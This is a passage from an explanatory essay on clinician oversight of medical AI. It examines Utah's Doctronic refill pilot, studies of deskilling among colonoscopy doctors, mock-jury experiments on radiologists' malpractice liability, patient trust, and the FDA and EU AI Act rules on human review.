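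The figures warrant caution because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case from information the AI had gathered and so may have agreed too readily. The sample was also small. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review, which should help with the concern about the reviewers.

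The office also said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. This shows very little about the AI, because a doctor was approving every renewal at the time. Even if none of the next 1,000 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Outside testers hired to attack the system found weaknesses. The office replied that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the release of controlled drugs.

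The head of Utah's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that members learned of the pilot from the news, and in March, 11 of them asked the state to halt it (Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). They cited the danger of automatically renewing drugs that have side effects or interact with other drugs. None of the five AI specialists who oversee the pilot is a doctor. As of early July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected to move to full automation soon.

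Better calibration would not fix the weakness behind the board's worry about interactions, because a system can't escalate a case over a fact it doesn't have. If a patient forgets to mention a drug that another doctor prescribed last month, the request looks routine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health records. It compares the information available to the system with what clinicians across the country usually have when they renew a prescription. That seems the right comparison, since a busy doctor may approve a refill after a glance at the chart. But she can usually open the full chart if something looks odd.

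Doctronic has also cited its own study, released in 2025, in which its system reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five online urgent-care visits and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). These results are encouraging about treatment in general, but to answer the objection, Doctronic would have to show that the system tended to escalate the visits where it and the clinicians disagreed.

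### Whether the human stays competent

All of these arrangements assume that the person who receives a difficult case can still handle it. The main evidence that this assumption might fail comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

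The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 with the AI-assisted ones included, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of examinations rose because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their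 waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

Another figure from the study supports the critics. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. The same software had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so one would have expected about 34%. The doctors may have become careless even with the AI running, but it seems at least as likely that something else, such as the workload or the patients, lowered detection in all the later examinations.

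Two other studies found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not fall. This study is the closer test of the Polish result because in both studies doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. But the Japanese doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have hidden a decline.

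Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. If AI does dull doctors' attention, the effect may therefore wear off once they stop using it. But the Norwegian measure excludes smaller polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors missed, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per examination didn't change.

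So the evidence that AI erodes skill is weak at present. Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. None of these studies tested how deferral would affect skill. The colonoscopy doctors still examined every patient, whereas a radiologist who never saw the scans tagged normal would read fewer than half as many and might gradually lose her sense of what a normal scan looks like.

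van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of those letters, argue that doctors will naturally practise less at whatever a reliable tool does for them, and that this is harmless if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. For experienced doctors like those in Norway, working without AI would cost patients little, because the AI did not help them find more polyps in the first place. The less experienced ones found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. They have the most to learn from practising alone, but their patients would lose the most from it, so simulation seems the better choice for them.

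## What juries, patients and regulators ask of the clinician

A doctor who keeps her skills may still hesitate to overrule an AI system if doing so could lose her a lawsuit. Courts have given little guidance so far. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

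### A radiologist who missed what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. In one sample, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

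Each participant read one of five versions of the case. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, an AI either also missed the abnormality or found it, and the text either gave the AI's error rate or omitted it. When the AI missed the abnormality, the stated rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal. When the AI found it, the stated rate was 50%, meaning that 50% of the scans it flags are normal. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who said no, and so sided with the patient.

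| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than with no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist gained no clear protection, because the differences from having no AI were only 6 and 2 points and could easily be chance.

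Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". That may partly explain the penalty, but a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning from any source has arguably done worse than one who had none. No version of the case had a human colleague spot the bleed, so the experiment can't show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

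In the bleed case, giving the error rate helped the radiologist by 24 points when the AI had found the bleed and by 16 points when it had missed it. In the cancer case, the gains were only 6 and 7 points, which could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

A juror also can't tell from the two error rates alone what share of bleeds the AI catches, because that depends on how common bleeds are. An AI with these rates catches about 92% of bleeds if 10% of scans show one, but only about half if 2% do. A juror who hears "1%" may well assume the AI is nearly perfect in both cases.

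A false alarm rate of 50% also excuses the radiologist less than participants seem to have thought. At that rate, half of flagged patients have a bleed. If the radiologist is as accurate as the doctor in the earlier worked example and reads the scan independently, her "no" lowers the chance of a bleed from 50% to about 18%, which is still a high risk for a patient about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse. She would have good reason to ask a colleague to look.

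### Reading the scan twice

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), the same group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist used the AI. A 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke had a brain scan to rule out bleeding before treatment with t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. The AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

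Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of them (74.7%) sided with the patient. The other 140 read that she had looked at it once without the AI and again with it, reaching the same conclusion both times, and 74 of them (52.9%) sided with the patient. The gap of 22 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that the figure for two readings is close to the earlier figure for a radiologist who used no AI.

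The two versions differ both in how many times the radiologist read the scan and in whether she formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants may have cared about either difference. A third group, in which she read the scan only once, before seeing the AI's answer, would help separate the two.

Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's also keeps it independent, but the second look could become a formality that satisfies a jury without catching errors. The second look also takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the longer reading time against the lower liability.

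### When the doctor follows the AI and harms the patient

In Bernstein and Baird's cases, the AI was never wrong when it disagreed with the radiologist. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had tested a more balanced set of cases with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated that experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US juries choose between experts hired by each side.

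In the story, Ella has ovarian cancer, and a hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and Ella is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose Ella received | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
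|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose Ella received, whether that dose was standard or unusual. They rated the doctor only 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one. German physicians also judged a doctor who gave the unusual dose much more favorably if the AI had recommended it. All of these effects are modest, and every average rating is above the midpoint of 4.

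Anderson warns that a physician who departs from the standard of care on an AI's advice can face legal jeopardy. Tacconelli and colleagues found little sign of this, since participants judged a doctor who accepted unusual advice about as reasonable as one who rejected it. They call the two ratings equivalent, but their generous definition allows a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.71 points between the best and worst ratings by US adults. The margin of error is more informative, and for US adults it rules out a difference of more than about 0.4 points in favour of accepting the advice or more than 0.1 points in favour of rejecting it.

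None of these experiments can predict a verdict. Participants answered alone after reading a short text, while real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then argue with each other. An expert who testifies that any competent radiologist would have seen the bleed might influence a jury far more than the AI. The comparisons between versions of the text are more trustworthy than the percentages, because all the groups had equally little information.

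### Why a doctor might follow advice she doubts

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios story about the 2025 experiment, reports Bernstein's concern that this legal risk will encourage "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests to protect themselves. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and she is right about 95 of them. If she overrules every flag, five patients go home with a serious problem that the AI is on record as having flagged. If she orders more tests for all 100, she avoids that risk with almost no downside for herself, but 95 people have needless tests. Baird makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients bear the anxiety and everyone shares the expense.

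It doesn't follow that a radiologist would be safer without the AI. In an invented example, she would miss 100 bleeds working alone, and every patient sues. The example uses the shares in the first table as her chance of losing each case, which is crude for the reasons just given. Without AI, she would lose about 56 cases. She then gets an AI that flags 60 of the 100 bleeds.

| What she does with the 60 correct flags | Bleeds missed | Cases lost |
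|---|---|---|
| Overrules all of them | 100 | 64 |
| Accepts 10 | 90 | 56 |
| Accepts 30 | 70 | 42 |

The AI makes each remaining miss harder to defend, but it also reduces the number of misses. The clinician's overall legal risk falls if she accepts more than about 10 of the 60. Mock-jury studies can't show this because the patient is harmed in every version of the case.

Whether the legal pressure is bad for patients depends on which mistake doctors are already making. The clinical officers at Penda Health often disregarded sound advice, and some fear of a lawsuit might have improved their decisions. In the experiments with planted errors, doctors already accepted too much wrong advice, and the same fear would make that worse. Following a false alarm can also do serious harm, for example if a stroke patient is left disabled because an AI wrongly reported a bleed and the doctor withheld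 t-PA. That patient could sue too, but participants in the Brown experiments didn't judge such a case.

### How disagreement looks to the patient

A doctor may worry about how it will look if she tells a patient that an AI disagrees with her. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State researchers in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioral therapy. Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

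When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the doctor's recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The effect on uncertainty was stronger among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

The researchers used a chatbot as Dr. Alex because they needed every participant to have much the same consultation. Both effects appeared only among participants who found him human-like. The session also concerned ordinary stress, so there was no illness to miss. Someone with chest pain who has known her doctor for ten years might react quite differently.

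It is reasonable for patients to see more uncertainty when two advisers disagree, because there usually is more. But a doctor should try to avoid seeming lazy. Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests that a doctor could convey the disagreement indirectly by telling the patient that one of her tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. That might keep the patient's confidence, but it partly hides what happened. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them when they use AI.

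Shyam Sundar, a co-author, makes the better suggestion that the doctor explain why the AI might disagree, for example because its data may have come mostly from patients unlike this one. The explanation shows the patient that the doctor has thought about the case, much as the first reading seems to have reassured the mock jurors. It also fits Pozzi and colleagues' advice to ask what a disagreement is about before deciding whose judgment should prevail.

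Doctors may overestimate how much patients dislike AI. In a November 2026 Gallup survey, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, 20 points below the patients' figure. Some of that gap may come from the wording, if the question to clinicians did not mention the power to override.

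Wording matters in these surveys. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans in an October Pew survey said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment. "Relied on" suggests a doctor who no longer checks the AI's advice, while Gallup's question described a doctor who could check it.

### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

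Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a health professional's decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient. Another is that the software does not analyze medical images, so a program that analyzes mammograms is a device even if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations.

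The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, sets out how to make such a review possible. The maker should state the software's purpose and the patients it is for, explain in plain language how the algorithm works and how it performed in testing, and show which facts about this patient the software used or lacked. Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet this standard, because a clinician who has to act at once, like Holm and colleagues' junior doctor, has no time for a review.

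Software can meet the test by allowing a clinician to check its advice, but she may not check it. In the first Lahore trial, for example, the patient's notes were enough to refute the ALS diagnosis, but flawed advice still lowered physicians' scores. Language models also make the test harder to apply, because they can always give reasons for their advice, whether or not those reasons produced it.

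Software that passes the test does not count as a device, so the FDA doesn't review it, and the clinician may be the only person outside the company who checks its advice. A stronger test would require the maker to show that typical users, given recommendations with known errors, reject a reasonable share of the wrong ones without rejecting many of the right ones.

### The European rule on oversight

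The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
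- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains how the Act divides responsibilities. The developer is responsible for the product's safety and for making oversight possible. The hospital must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. That person is usually the clinician, who depends on a system that other people designed and bought. Neither she nor the hospital can always verify the instructions that came with it.

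The requirement that clinicians stay aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14. The Lahore physicians were still susceptible to flawed advice after training, and many clinicians get no training. Yesil reports that 89% of healthcare providers had used AI over the past year but only 20% had received formal training in it. Article 14 also doesn't require a second opinion in medicine, though it does for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

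Hospitals and developers have more time to prepare for the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification under other EU laws, and the Act puts medical devices in this group. Until then, the existing rules for medical devices still apply.

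### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for an AI's safety from its developers to doctors. They use the thyroid case described earlier, in which a specialist and an AI tool disagree about a lump. If the specialist overrules the tool and the lump is cancer, the mock jury findings suggest that the tool's warning would count against her. A needless biopsy is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed cancer, so she has a strong reason to follow the tool's warning even when she disagrees with it and the final decision is hers.

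The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes clinicians can care for patients while reliably catching complex systems' errors. In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarized by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in the same journal, Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight symbolic because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to a cursory approval. They add that in poorer countries, where clinicians see very many patients, requiring a clinician to be constantly available is unrealistic and may even increase the risk.

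Both groups would put more responsibility on others. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the organisations that design and deploy these tools to be liable, and communities to be able to suspend harmful ones. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now, and later to evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision.

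Defenders of the duty mostly agree that a clinician's presence is not enough. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a comment in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that human judgment protects patients when the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene. A hospital can check most of these conditions. For instance, if its radiologists have 20 seconds per scan, it should not count their approval as a review.

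Patients also want clinicians to keep the duty. In an international survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients said an endoscopist needed to oversee the AI. Physicians hold similar views. In the survey by the physician network Sermo that EMARKETER reports, none thought AI should manage routine decisions without a physician's oversight. Like the earlier figure on final authority, these figures are weak evidence of what works.

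How much a reviewer helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. The radiologists in Gaube's study rejected about half of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, a reviewer who sees 1,000 recommendations, a quarter of them wrong, rejects about 125 wrong ones and 75 right ones. If only 2% are wrong, she rejects about 10 wrong ones and 98 right ones. In the 2% case, her review would do more harm than good if her answer replaced the AI's. But if each rejection led to another test or a colleague's opinion, the hospital would catch 10 errors with 108 extra checks, which would be worthwhile for torn aortas but not for mild rashes.

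This supports the proposal in *Balancing Innovation and Control* to match the amount of human oversight to the harm an error could do. Under that proposal, uses such as diagnosis, triage and treatment would keep human review, but not every output would need it. Even within diagnosis, the stakes vary too much for a single rule to suit every case.

Clinicians may also be held liable when the review fails. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators, because physicians seem to control how the technology is used. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also called for AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

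Shielding doctors completely from liability for following an AI would go too far, because they would have less reason to look for the missing electromyogram. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. Along these lines, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers be responsible for documenting limits and validating updates, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the individual patient. The thyroid specialist would then have to explain why she thought the lump was a cyst, but she would not be responsible if the tool's accuracy had declined since the hospital bought it.
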